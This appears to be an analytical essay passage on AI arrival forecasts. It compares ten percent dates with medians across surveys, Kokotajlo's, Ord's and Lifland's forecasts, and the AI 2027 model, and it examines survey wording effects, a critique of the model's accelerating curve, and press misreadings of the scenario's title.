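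Finally, 2027 is the ten percent date of an average forecast, and few of the researchers may have held that view themselves. A minority who expect AI very soon can bring the average to 10 percent on their own. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests describing the median respondent instead. It combines the questions about tasks and occupations, and gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103. A lognormal curve through these points reaches 10 percent in about 2042. Some of the 15-year difference comes from including occupations, which respondents expected to take much longer, and some from using the median instead of the average.

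The comparison between Kokotajlo and Ord has fewer of these problems. Ord published both forecasts in the same essay, and although their thresholds differ, both describe AI that would change the world very quickly. Their ten percent dates are 2027 and 2029, and their medians are 2030 and 2038. Lifland's January forecast has a median between theirs and a ten percent date no later than 2028.

### Years and ratios

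The forecasts' ten percent dates are closer together in years than their medians. The table has five forecasts with both a ten percent date and a median, not counting the historical ones and Lifland's, whose ten percent date is only a limit. The ten percent dates span 10 years, from 2027 to 2037, and the medians span 86 years, from 2030 to 2116. Without the forecast for every occupation, which is much later than the others, the ranges are 7 and 27 years.

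But any forecaster's ten percent date has to fall between the present and her median. If her median is about four years away, there isn't much room for her ten percent date to differ from anyone else's. Comparing waiting times as ratios helps show whether forecasters agree more about ten percent dates than about medians. The table below counts years from the date of each forecast.

| Forecast | Years to ten percent date | Years to median | Median wait divided by ten percent wait |
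|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, top-expert AI | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ord, transformative AI | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, AGI | 8 | 31 | 4 |
| Researchers in 2023, every task | 4 | 24 | 6 |
| Researchers in 2023, every occupation | 14 | 93 | 7 |

The longest wait for a ten percent chance is 14 times the shortest, and the longest median wait is 23 times the shortest. Without the forecast for every occupation, both ratios fall to about 8. By this measure, the forecasters agree only slightly more about early dates than about medians, or no more at all if that forecast is excluded.

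Ord's wait is three times as long as Kokotajlo's at both the ten percent date and the median, so his forecast is roughly Kokotajlo's stretched threefold. When one forecast is a stretched copy of another, the gap in years is always smaller at the early end. Here it is two years at the ten percent date and eight at the median, so they can seem to agree about the near future even though they disagree by the same factor throughout.

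In the researchers' forecasts, the wait for every occupation is 3.5 times as long as the wait for tasks at the ten percent date and 3.9 times as long at the median. These ratios look similar, but the gap in years grows from 10 to 69.

Some pairs agree more about early dates even when their waits are compared as ratios. Ord and the 2023 researchers had ten percent waits of 3 and 4 years but median waits of 12 and 24. This is closer to the case of Forecasters A and B in the previous section, who shared a ten percent date but had very different spreads. By the same measure, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the 2023 researchers agree more about medians, with ten percent waits of 8 and 4 years and median waits of 31 and 24.

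The ratios are sensitive to rounding when a wait is very short. If Kokotajlo's ten percent date was 18 months away instead of a year, the factor of 8 between the longest and shortest ten percent waits would fall to about 5, and early dates would look more tightly clustered than medians. Five forecasts with different thresholds aren't enough to determine whether they are.

Surveys of individuals offer another test, because every respondent answers about the same threshold at the same time. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and thinkers in AI safety, agreed to publish their AGI forecasts. The middle half of their dates for a 25 percent chance of AGI ran from about 2028 to 2032, and the middle half of their median dates ran from about 2032 to 2037. These figures are approximate because a forum commenter read them off a chart. The two ranges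 are almost equally wide in years, but the attendees agreed less about the earlier date in relative terms. Across these ranges, the waits for a 25 percent chance differed by a factor of about three, and the median waits by a factor of less than two.

By the commenter's reading of the 2023 survey, there is far more disagreement among ordinary AI researchers than in the main table. The middle half of their 25 percent dates ran from about 2030 to 2100, and the middle half of their medians from about 2045 to some time after 2120, so individual researchers disagree by decades about early dates as well as medians. The close agreement in the main table is mostly between a few well-known forecasters and an average.

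### Similar dates and different chances

Two forecasters can reach a 10 percent chance at similar dates and still give very different chances by a particular year, because the probabilities rise quickly in the early years. Kokotajlo gives a 28 percent chance of top-expert AI by the end of the current presidential term in January 2029, while Ord gives just under a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by then. Kokotajlo's chance passes 50 percent in 2030, and Ord's is about 20 percent by 2031.

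A forecaster with a later median can still give a higher chance of early arrival. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives AGI a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Kokotajlo's median is four years earlier, but he gives only a 10 percent chance by 2027. Part of this difference comes from the threshold, since Alexander's, AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge work jobs, is easier to reach than Kokotajlo's, AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Alexander also says that his later dates leave room for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", which widens his forecast without lowering the early probabilities much.

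Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls Anthropic's prediction very unlikely to come true and gives powerful AI, by its own definition, about a 6 percent chance by early 2027. That is far from Anthropic's prediction but close to Kokotajlo's forecast, which reaches 10 percent during 2027. Someone can reject a prediction that powerful AI will arrive next year and still think there is a serious chance that it will.

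The older forecasts had ten percent dates much further away. In 2020, Cotra's ten percent date was about 12 years away and her median about 30. In 2021, Karnofsky's ten percent date was less than 15 years away and his median about 39. Cotra's ten percent date of about 2032 is now almost the same as Metaculus's median for the first general AI system, though the two forecasts use different thresholds.

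### Researchers who give early arrival almost no chance

Some forecasters give early dates almost no probability. According to AI Impacts, a quarter of respondents to the 2023 survey gave full automation less than a 1 percent chance by 2048. Kokotajlo gives top-expert AI a 27 percent chance by 2028. No reasonable adjustment for the different thresholds would make these forecasts reach 10 percent at the same date. Another quarter of respondents gave full automation more than a 60 percent chance by 2048, so the average combines two groups that disagree about whether it is likely within 25 years.

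The sceptical quarter may be less sceptical about AI than the figure suggests. The question covers physical work, so a respondent might think that AI will soon do most office work and still doubt that robots will be able to do plumbing by 2048. She could expect transformative AI, as Ord defines it, long before full automation, and her answer wouldn't show this.

It is also unclear how well the share of sceptics in the survey reflects the field. Portfolio reports that the later AI Impacts survey probably includes too few people from leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. This would overstate the share of sceptics if people at those companies tend to expect AI sooner. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include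 too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would understate it.

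## How far can the early end of a forecast be trusted?

Most published ten percent dates come from surveys or from models with inputs estimated by judgement. In both, some choices of method barely change the median but can shift the ten percent date by years.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts asked every timing question in its 2023 survey in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities version, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of arrival to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. In the fixed-years version, the other half estimated the probability of arrival by three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Either way, each person supplied three points on a cumulative curve.

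AI Impacts then averaged the gamma curves it had fitted to each person's three points. For 2027, for example, it took the mean of the chances of arrival by 2027 on all the curves. The published 10 percent date is the year in which the mean chance of arrival reaches 10 percent.

Only the people who got the fixed-probabilities version gave their own date for a 10 percent chance. The earliest date in the other version was 2033, so nobody in that half of the survey gave an estimate for 2027. Their contribution to the "10 percent by 2027" result comes entirely from the lower end of the fitted curves. Suppose one of them gave a 20 percent chance within ten years, 36 percent within twenty and 67 percent within fifty. A gamma curve runs through all three points and gives an 8.5 percent chance within four years. It would give the same figure even if she thought four years was far too soon.

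The way respondents' forecasts are combined also affects the early end. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used a different method on a 2019 survey of 296 machine learning researchers. It took the median across respondents of each of the gamma curve's two parameters, shape and scale, because earlier research suggested that this gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to extreme answers. The paper also applied the AI Impacts method to the same data. The median date was about 2060 by either method, but the paper's own method gave a steeper curve, which reaches 10 percent later when the median is the same. The choice between two reasonable methods therefore changed the early end of the forecast but barely moved the median. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the gamma curve itself caused part of the steepness, since it has to climb to 100 percent even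 if some respondents think that AI may never arrive.

The answers that go into the curves are often quick guesses. Zhang and colleagues excluded 12 people whose probability of arrival fell as the dates got later, which is impossible for a cumulative forecast. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6 percent of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

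### What the wording changes

Survey respondents gave different forecasts depending on whether they were asked for the year when a given probability would be reached or the probability by a given year. A person with a settled forecast would give the same curve either way. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for machines that beat people at every task was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same bias, and Zhang and colleagues found that fixing the probabilities shortened timelines by 57 percent. This may be because respondents are then asked when the chance will reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, on the assumption that it eventually will. There is no obvious way to tell which version comes closer to what people believe, and AI Impacts pools the two.

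The wording of the event matters more than the framing, as the dates for "every task" (2027 and 2047) and "all occupations" (2037 and 2116) show. The medians for these two questions were more than sixty years apart in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the gap isn't limited to one sample. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point out that respondents were prepared differently for the two questions. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured such a job will probably give a later date for all jobs. Thinking about a hard case could improve the forecast or distort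 it.

The effect on the early end is clearest at a fixed date that matters to planners, such as 2030. A lognormal curve through the two published dates for "every task" gives about a 19 percent chance by 2030. The same calculation for "all occupations" gives about 4 percent. Using the median respondent's answers to both questions combined, as in the alternative analysis that put the ten percent date around 2042, gives a chance under 1 percent. All three figures come from one survey of one group of people in the same month.

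### Ten percent dates that have passed

Some surveys are old enough to check. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. About 550 people received the questionnaire and 170 replied. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The table shows their median year for 10 percent, followed by the 10 percent dates from the AI Impacts surveys. For the 2016 survey, the table uses the figure from its 2018 paper, a 10 percent chance within nine years.

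| Survey | Event | Ten percent date | Passed by October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, Greek AI association | Most professions | 2020 | Yes |
| 2012–13, AGI conferences | Most professions | 2022 | Yes |
| 2012–13, philosophy and theory conference | Most professions | 2023 | Yes |
| 2012–13, most cited authors | Most professions | 2024 | Yes |
| 2012–13, all four groups | Most professions | 2022 | Yes |
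| 2016, AI researchers | Every task | 2025 | Yes |
| 2022, AI researchers | Every task | 2029 | No |
| 2023, AI researchers | Every task | 2027 | No |
| 2023, AI researchers | Every occupation | 2037 | No |

No machine could do most human professions as well as a typical person by the end of 2024, and none could do every task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2025. All the dates marked "yes" therefore passed without the event. Whether the 2012–13 respondents' ten percent date has passed depends partly on how you summarise their replies. Across the 170 replies from all four groups, the median was 2022, which has passed, but the mean was 2036, because people could choose any year up to 5000 and a few chose very late ones.

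One missed ten percent date, meaning one that passes without the predicted event, is very weak evidence against a forecaster. If she is well calibrated, about nine in ten of her ten percent dates should be missed. If she says 10 percent when the evidence supports only 1 percent, 99 in 100 should be missed. A miss is therefore only 1.1 times as likely if she is exaggerating, and someone who began with even odds between the two possibilities should now put the chance of exaggeration at 52 percent. Starting from even odds, it would take 25 independent misses to reach ten to one odds that she is exaggerating. A single arrival by a ten percent date would give ten to one odds that she is well calibrated.

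The six misses in the table are also far from independent, and together they amount to little more than one observation. Four groups forecast the same event at about the same time, some people belonged to more than one group, and if AI had not arrived by 2025, it had not arrived by 2020 either. A lognormal curve through the overall 10 and 50 percent dates from 2012–13 gives only about a 20 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2026, so those respondents thought it most likely that such machines would not exist today.

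The usual ways of scoring forecasters don't help much in judging the early end of a forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Saying 10 percent when the right figure is 1 percent worsens the average score by 0.09 squared, or about 0.008, while someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. A forecaster could overstate the probability of every early date by this much and still have a good record.

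Another complaint about past forecasts is that they always put AI about the same distance away. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people are asked. Their review of earlier polls includes some examples of premature confidence. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 17 percent of the answers put adult human-level intelligence in computers 20 years away, in 1992. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 6 of 123 votes were for machines that could simulate every aspect of human intelligence within ten years, while 50 were for more than fifty years and another 50 for "never".

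The wait until the ten percent date shrank from about ten years in 2012–13 to nine in 2016, seven in 2022 and four in 2023. The thresholds and methods differ too much for this to be a clean trend, but the wait would have stayed about the same if the date had merely moved with the calendar.

Events in the years before a forecast date can be more informative than whether AI arrived by that date. The three participants in the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines* gave dates and also described how progress would look along the way. A commenter later judged that Kokotajlo's picture of 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive, and that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario. Such comparisons test the forecasts years before their dates arrive, though they don't establish whose ten percent date was right.

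### The early end of a model

Habryka's warning that the graphs in the *AI Timelines* dialogue were not robust at either end also applies to timeline models. A typical model has inputs such as AI's current ability and rate of improvement. The forecaster gives each input a range, the computer draws thousands of random combinations, and each combination produces an arrival date. The median reflects the middle of the ranges, where the forecaster has usually thought hardest. The ten percent date comes from unusual combinations and can depend heavily on one assumption that puts many runs at early dates.

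The best-documented example is the model published alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025. It forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that does the job of an AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One version extrapolated time horizons, a measure from the research group METR. A system has an 80 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, doubling every 4.5 months. The forecasters then chose the horizon at which they expected a superhuman coder. One chose 1.5 months, and Lifland chose ten years.

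titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), written by a computational physicist under a pseudonym, concentrates on one of the growth curves. The forecasters gave roughly 40 percent of their probability to steady doubling and another 40 percent or so to an accelerating curve in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Under the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time taken by *n* doublings is

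4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes. Every time horizon, including an infinite one, therefore arrives within 45 months of the start, no matter how capable AI was initially.

A Reddit user had already tried replacing the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still around mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035. The table below shows the effect on the two curves without the model's other adjustments. The target is tasks of 1.5 months, at 167 working hours a month.

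| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Months to target, steady doubling | Months to target, accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 46 | 206 | 45 |

Making the first AI 60 billion times worse adds more than 13 years to the steady forecast but only about 15 months to the accelerating one.

This affects the ten percent date more than the median because the model is a mixture, like the earlier ones in which a forecaster doubts whether the present path is enough. If the accelerating curve has 45 percent of the weight and the other curves contribute little in the first years, the ten percent date is the date by which 22 percent of the accelerating runs have arrived. So it depends mostly on that weight, the initial doubling time and the 10 percent shortening. titotal points out that the original model treated the 10 percent figure as certain,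 although it was among the most influential numbers in the calculation.

Lifland thought it reasonable for the 10th percentile to stay roughly the same across different starting points, since growth might accelerate from any of them, and noted that the medians in a critic's tests did vary, from 2027 to 2035. He later conceded that the behaviour was unreasonable for very low starting points. He explained that the estimated chance of acceleration was for AI as it was in 2025, and that he would have given a much lower one if AI had been much weaker. On this view, the nanosecond test uses the model outside the range it was built for. That is a fair reply, but it means that the early probabilities came mainly from a judgement that acceleration was about 45 percent likely, and depended little on the data on time horizons.

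One argument for that judgement is that METR had measured a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, against 7 months for 2019–2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo also thought that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. titotal answers that the recent speed-up rests on few data points and could be temporary, and that many other curves also grow faster than exponentially. After the critique, the forecasters dropped one of their original arguments and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes.

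Lifland also maintained that someone sure that the growth in time horizons was not inherently accelerating would still get more than a 10 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, if they accepted the rest of the model. That probability comes largely from the assumption that AI would speed up AI research on the way to a superhuman coder. *The practical value of flawed models*, a mostly admiring response to titotal, is by someone who had earlier set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero when trying out the code, because it looked suspicious.

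The AI Futures Project later changed its assumption about research speed-ups as well. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the criticised model that December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, in significant part because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. This revision, made within eight months, moved the forecast by more than the time between the old model's start and its early dates. The group's 2026 updates brought the dates forward again, but by less.

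Forecasters' models and beliefs also influence each other. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He has said elsewhere that he tried not to tune the model to his existing beliefs but probably did so to some extent. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in significant part because of the model. A ten percent date from such a model is partly a forecaster's judgement, stated more explicitly. Stating it explicitly is useful, because titotal was able to work out what was wrong with the accelerating curve from the forecasters' published description.

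### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on such numbers. They discuss the probability that AI causes human extinction, but much of their argument also applies to arrival dates. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine. A probability can provide one if it comes from a record of similar events, as an insurer's estimate of car accidents does, or from a well-tested theory of how the event comes about. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither exists for AI catastrophe, which leaves only forecasters' personal judgement. Good results on ordinary questions tell us little about forecasters' skill at predicting an event without precedent.

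Survey evidence partly supports doubts about the early end of a forecast. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how researchers asked the question. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events.

Arrival dates are somewhat easier to forecast than extinction, because 10 percent is not a tiny probability and forecasters can compare their expectations with intermediate steps as they happen, such as AI systems completing longer tasks. But the 2030 figures above still range from under 1 percent to 19 percent, which is very wide for a single survey.

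In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor repeated that estimates of AI risk lack a sound basis, and recommended policies that remain useful, or at least do little harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They also argued that AI's effects on the economy would take decades to unfold. Later that year they wrote a joint article with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade, and that if it did arrive and spread in the near future, it would not be a normal technology.

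The standard reply is that refusing to give a probability still implies one. A minister who decides against preparing for transformative AI within five years because nobody can say how likely it is makes the same choice as one who is confident it won't happen. If she would have prepared at a 10 percent chance, she is acting as if the chance were lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to take decades, which also implies a low probability of early upheaval, though they don't give a number.

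That reply is right about decisions, but it establishes less than people sometimes claim. The minister's choice shows only whether she is acting as if the probability is above or below some threshold, and she may have other reasons for it, such as thinking that the proposed law would do harm. The reply also doesn't support any particular estimate. If 10 percent came from a poorly built model, it is still a bad estimate after she admits that she is implicitly using another one.

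In a similar exchange over *AI 2027*, titotal objected most strongly to people basing life decisions on toy models, and some readers asked which better model they should use instead. Someone who has to choose a career this year can't wait for a model with strong empirical support, but can give an unreliable model less weight and consider how good the choice would be if the model's dates were wrong.

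One answer to both sides is to state a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A forecaster may have good reason to rule out a median of 2060 but no reason to prefer 2040 to 2045, and a range lets her say so. Whether the range is too wide to be useful depends on the decision. If a measure is worth taking at any chance above 0.1 percent, all three of the survey's figures for 2030 support it, so the dispute over wording and averaging doesn't matter. If it is worth taking only above 10 percent, one figure supports it and two do not, so the survey can't settle whether to take it.

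## How do debates go wrong when one date stands for a whole forecast?

People who argue about AI timelines usually exchange single years. In the Forethought essay, Ord suggests that this causes a substantial amount of their disagreement, because they are describing "different parts of the same elephant". AI boosters and people who fear catastrophe both focus on the next few years, because a transformation that soon would matter enormously and has a decent chance of happening. More conservative commentators focus on later years, which they think are likelier. Ord says that both groups are right under his own forecast.

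Ord's numbers support this. A lognormal curve through his 10 percent date and median gives transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within three years and about a 25 percent chance of arriving in ten to twenty. So it could come very soon, but it is more likely to take ten to twenty years than just a few. Ord's forecast doesn't support the claim that it will probably take more than twenty years, because the chance of that is only about one in three.

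### "It could" and "it probably won't"

Suppose one person says that transformative AI could come within five years, and another answers that it will probably take twenty. Only the second claim is about the median, so the two are compatible, even though the second sounds like a denial. Forecaster B, from the earlier example, could sincerely make both claims, since her median is 25 years and she gives a 17 percent chance of arrival within five. To contradict the first speaker, the second would have to argue that arrival within five years is very unlikely.

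Arguments about bottlenecks often support a later median without showing that early arrival is unlikely. After the release of *AI 2027*, a reader asked Kokotajlo about an OpenAI researcher's view that a shortage of data and slow experiments would hold back AI that improves itself. Kokotajlo replied that everyone already knew about such bottlenecks, and that the researcher hadn't explained why they would add up to a decade or more instead of a year. A bottleneck that might delay AI by ten years can move a median much later, but it makes early arrival very unlikely only if a delay of just one year is also very unlikely.

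Sometimes one side wants a date that will probably turn out right, while the other wants one that will get people ready in time. In the comments on Ord's essay, one reader argued that leading figures in AI should be a bit conservative about the dates they publish. Another replied that someone could just as reasonably think it prudent to warn people about a large risk that might come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is below 50 percent.

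### How *AI 2027* got its year

The longest-running dispute of this kind is about the title of *AI 2027*. The scenario describes AI companies automating their own research during 2027 and reaching superintelligence around the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) includes a history of both lead forecasters' median dates for AGI. The table adds the April 2026 figures.

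| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when writing began, and nobody else's view had much influence on it. Lifland wrote most of the first draft, set in 2027, when his own median was eleven years later. A co-author later said the group wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee, but conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between the authors' views.

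In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. The group considered shifting the story back a year but decided against it because the rewriting would have taken a lot of time and hardly changed the story's implications. Kokotajlo says they would have done it if the evidence had made 2027 implausible. At the launch, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year "and because it would be annoying to change". He added that other members of the team, himself included, had later medians, and suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast.

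A footnote on the scenario's front page also gave the authors' later medians, and Kokotajlo mentioned the difference between his mode and median in an early press interview. He said afterwards he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it.

Writing a scenario step by step also tends to produce an early date. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a wild event that has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. An author who always writes the most likely next month will leave it out every time, yet there is a 60 percent chance of at least one such event over thirty months. One sympathetic reviewer of the scenario argued that surprises would delay AI on balance, because a war over Taiwan or strict regulation could set it back by more than a lucky breakthrough could speed it up. A story without surprises will then give an earlier date than its author's median, even if every step in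 it is the most plausible one.

### A scenario reported as a prediction

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released its new model with later dates, and in January several news outlets reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The business magazine Inc. ran *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which begins with the claim that he "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027".

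Inc. misread the story as well as its status. In the scenario, April 2027 is when an American company has just built a superhuman coder. Superintelligence comes about eight months later, and only one of the two endings has AI killing nearly everyone, in 2030. Lifland told AXRP that many of the authors put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everybody close to 50 percent, and that his own estimate is now lower.

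Some of the AI Futures Project's own wording made such a mistake easier. On its *About Us* page, the group explains that its role-playing exercise starts in April 2027 of the scenario because that is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The reasons it gives are about conditions, such as weak security at AI companies and governments that have not yet intervened, but a hurried reader could take the phrase as a confident claim about the month.

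Other reports were closer to the truth. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) says the scenario predicted the destruction of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, more accurately says the scenario "envisioned" it. The Guardian's reporter also noted that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, and quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and were now a bit longer still. But the story opens by saying he has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and someone who read only the headline and first paragraph would conclude that he had once been confident of 2027.

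### A mode compared with a median

The same news stories made a less obvious numerical mistake by setting the old date, 2027, beside a new date for superintelligence, 2034, which suggested a delay of about seven years. The AI Futures Project said that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared an old mode with the new model's output with every input set to its median. All four had also credited that output to Kokotajlo, although the website was showing the results for Lifland's settings.

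The change is much smaller if you compare median with median and mode with mode. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. His modal year moved from 2027 to 2028, or perhaps 2029 by Lifland's account.

The group accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the website. It also pointed out that a model run with median inputs doesn't always give the median date. Lifland's own forecasts show how subtracting medians can mislead. When he spoke to AXRP, his median was 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for top-expert AI, but his median for the step between them was about 1.25 years, not three. Both stages have long tails of late outcomes, and when you add two such waits, the median of the total is later than the sum of the two medians.

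### A later median and the early risk

The day after the Guardian's story, eWeek published *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). The headline fairly describes a later median, which does mean more expected time. But it is a mistake to treat the danger in the next few years as over.

Kokotajlo's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much a later median lowers the probability of early AGI. Lifland recalled on AXRP that after the January change, Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20 percent chance by the end of 2027. A lognormal curve through that figure and his new median has a spread of about 1.1. If his spread was the same at publication, when his median was in mid-2028, he then gave AGI about a 44 percent chance by the end of 2027. On this estimate, the early probability fell by more than half but was still about one in five.

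A median can move without the early probability falling this much. In the earlier example of people who differ only in their trust in the present path, the median doubled from 14 years to 28 while the ten percent date moved by seven months. Readers of a news report that gives only the two medians can't tell that kind of change from Kokotajlo's.

By April 2026, three months after the headlines, Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier again, to mid-2029, which was still about a year later than at publication. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's August review, estimates that AI has progressed 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the two years between publication and the scenario's superhuman coder would stretch to between 27 and 34 months, which puts its arrival between mid-2027 and early 2028. This crude extension assumes the pace won't change,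 and the review's own medians are later. It does show that progress can be slower than in the scenario and the superhuman coder can still arrive quite soon.

### The argument over the title

Critics of the title mostly worried about what would happen when 2027 ended. One wrote on a forum that the authors were "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term attention, at the expense of people who had been more careful. The critic had not complained beforehand because they expected that complaining would make no difference. An author replied that the group had interviewed the critic early in the project and would probably have chosen another title if asked to.

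The group had surveyed its members on the name. The options included "What 2027 Looks Like", "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Kokotajlo liked the first because it recalled *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast he had published in 2021 that held up well. In hindsight, one author thought only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better than the chosen title. But the web address the group planned for that title still contained the year. A reader also objected that the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like, since most of it is about how and when powerful AI arrives.

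A more relaxed commenter argued that the title would matter little. If AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody still expects it to be a normal technology, nobody will hold the title against its authors. If it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. The argument leaves out a middle case, in which AI is plainly very powerful by then but still some way from automating its own development. That outcome is quite likely on the authors' own medians, and people could then reasonably disagree about whether the forecast had failed.

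Another reader urged the group to rename the scenario and publicize the change, suggesting "If AI was 2027". The reader argued that many people judge public figures by the impression they already have, so when they finally notice the later dates, they will assume the forecasters changed their predictions to fit events. An author answered that renaming the scenario seemed a very burdensome way to repeat what the group had said from the beginning. The group planned instead to publish a second scenario set around Lifland's median, so that no single year would stand for its views.

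Lifland said on AXRP that the name "AI 2027" was one reason some readers fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed that it wasn't the authors' median. He also thought many people had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come quickly.

Putting a forecast's most likely year in a title is risky because a skewed forecast peaks early. Even if Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast is well calibrated, there is a 73 percent chance that its most likely year, 2028, will end without top-expert AI. Ord expects some of this trouble when 2027 ends because, although academics may read a named year as a median, most people read it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

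### Disagreements that remain

You can check whether two people disagree by asking both for the chance of the same event by the same date. Single years are a poor guide. One reviewer noted that in April 2025, the AGI forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold both peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. Two people reading the same graph could have quoted dates more than three years apart, one citing the peak and the other the median.

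Amodei's forecasts conflict with some others even when whole distributions are compared. In January 2025 he called 2026 or 2027 the most likely time for AI smarter than almost all humans. A month later he wrote that it would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The first part is compatible with many forecasts, since "possibly" could mean 10 percent, but "almost certainly" suggests a probability of at least 90 percent by the end of 2030.

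Few published forecasts come near Amodei's 90 percent. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at the time, and with the spread calculated above, he would have given top-expert AI about a 70 percent chance by the end of 2030. Ord's 2026 forecast gives transformative AI slightly under 20 percent by then. Some of the difference between Ord and Amodei comes from the threshold, because Ord's includes a doubling of the rate of scientific progress. But Amodei's odds are 9 to 1 and Ord's are about 1 to 4, so to reach Amodei's view, Ord would need evidence about 36 times as likely if Amodei is right as if Amodei is wrong. A change of wording can't close a gap that large. Most forecasts also have a long right tail, and Amodei's statement leaves hardly any room for one.

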